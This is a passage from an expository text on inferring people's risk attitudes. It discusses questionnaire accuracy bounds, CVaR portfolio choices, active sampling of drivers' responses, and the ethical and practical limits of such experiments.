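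Liu and colleagues prove that the probability assigned to the right candidate approaches 1 exponentially fast, but the guarantee applies only to very long questionnaires. With five candidates, 90 per cent accuracy, a tenth of questions spent on random pairs and 95 per cent confidence, the bound rules nothing out until about 4.4 million questions. It is this loose because the proof uses only the random questions that happen to compare the truth with a particular rival, which are 1 per cent of the total. Real questionnaires should need far fewer questions. If every question separated the two leading candidates and mistakes were independent, two matching answers would give odds of 81 to 1. The case for using the method therefore depends on its numerical experiments, in which Liu and colleagues report accurate results.

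Similar candidates are hard to tell apart with any method. Someone with α = 0.5 values the original gamble at 8, and someone with α = 0.52 values it at 8.46. Even with the best sure amount to offer, about 8.23, either person would be close to indifferent. Liu and colleagues show that as two candidates get closer, the power to distinguish them shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance between them, so they recommend a short list of clearly different types. For driving, these might be conservative, moderate and aggressive.

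A single choice can be demanding. The sample question describes two portfolios, each with 11 numbers that give the loss at every tenth percentile. If we draw straight lines between these points, portfolio B has the better CVaR for α below 0.2 and above about 0.94, and portfolio A has the better CVaR in between. Someone who chooses B could therefore be either extremely cautious or almost risk-neutral, and only a further question could show which.

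### Choosing what a driver has to respond to

A car can't hand the driver behind it a questionnaire, but it can influence which situations that driver faces. Chen and colleagues, whose 2019 work extends the envelope method for driving, use this influence to avoid redundant observations. Two cuts to the envelope that run in almost the same direction usually remove much the same region, so the leading car looks for a manoeuvre that should lead to a new direction:

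1. For each manoeuvre it could make, it predicts the situation the driver would face next.
2. It draws random responses by the driver and computes the direction of the cut that each would give.
3. It compares these directions with those of earlier cuts that removed something.
4. It picks a manoeuvre at random, with higher probabilities for those that lead to less familiar directions.

In one example with three manoeuvres, the probabilities at the seventh step were 51, 31 and 17 per cent. The car made the first manoeuvre, and at step 8 the driver's response removed a region that ordinary sampling, in another run, had still not reached by step 47. These are two individual runs, so comparing them does not measure the average gain. Chen and colleagues report that their method converged faster overall and with less variation than the original method.

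The direction of a cut doesn't determine how much it removes. In the earlier driving example, the driver's costs for braking, steady speed and acceleration were 4, 4 and 16, and the cut limited the probability of acceleration to 1/3. Changing the ideal gap behind a steady leader from 3 to 6 made the costs about 1.4, 0 and 23. The two cuts have a similarity of more than 0.99 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, so the method would rate the second as almost redundant. Yet the second cut lowers the limit on the probability of acceleration from 1/3 to 0.25 or less.

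Active sampling can also change the envelope it is meant to measure. The envelope includes the driver's beliefs about how often the leader brakes, and if the leader brakes more often because braking is informative, the driver has reason to revise those beliefs.

### Risks that nobody should stage

The most informative situations may be unethical to create. Braking hard in front of strangers on the road would reveal how cautious they are, but it could also injure them. Chen and colleagues suggest that a factory robot might need to learn a worker's attitude to risk within a single task. It would also be unethical for the robot to do this by making the task more dangerous. A simulator would be safe, but people would have much less reason to be careful in it.

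Money is easier to control, although large losses are still a problem. An experimenter can run the gamble on 2 or −4 with real money, but testing the effect of scale also requires larger stakes. If those stakes are hypothetical, people may appear less cautious than they are, as Holt and Laury's participants did. An entropic person might then accept the gamble at both scales, and the test would not identify them as entropic.

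People can also game adaptive questions when the experimenter pays for one of them at random. Someone who notices that accepting a gamble raises the sure amounts offered later can accept early gambles for that reason, and will look bolder than they are. The experimenter can prevent this by fixing the paid question in advance and keeping it separate from the adaptive ones, but people then have less reason to answer the adaptive ones carefully.

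Cheng and colleagues point out that an observer has limited influence over a task such as driving, because cars have to obey physical laws. The observer may therefore have to wait for informative situations to occur, or ask people about financial risks and hope that the answers also apply to driving, although different measures of risk-taking agree only weakly.
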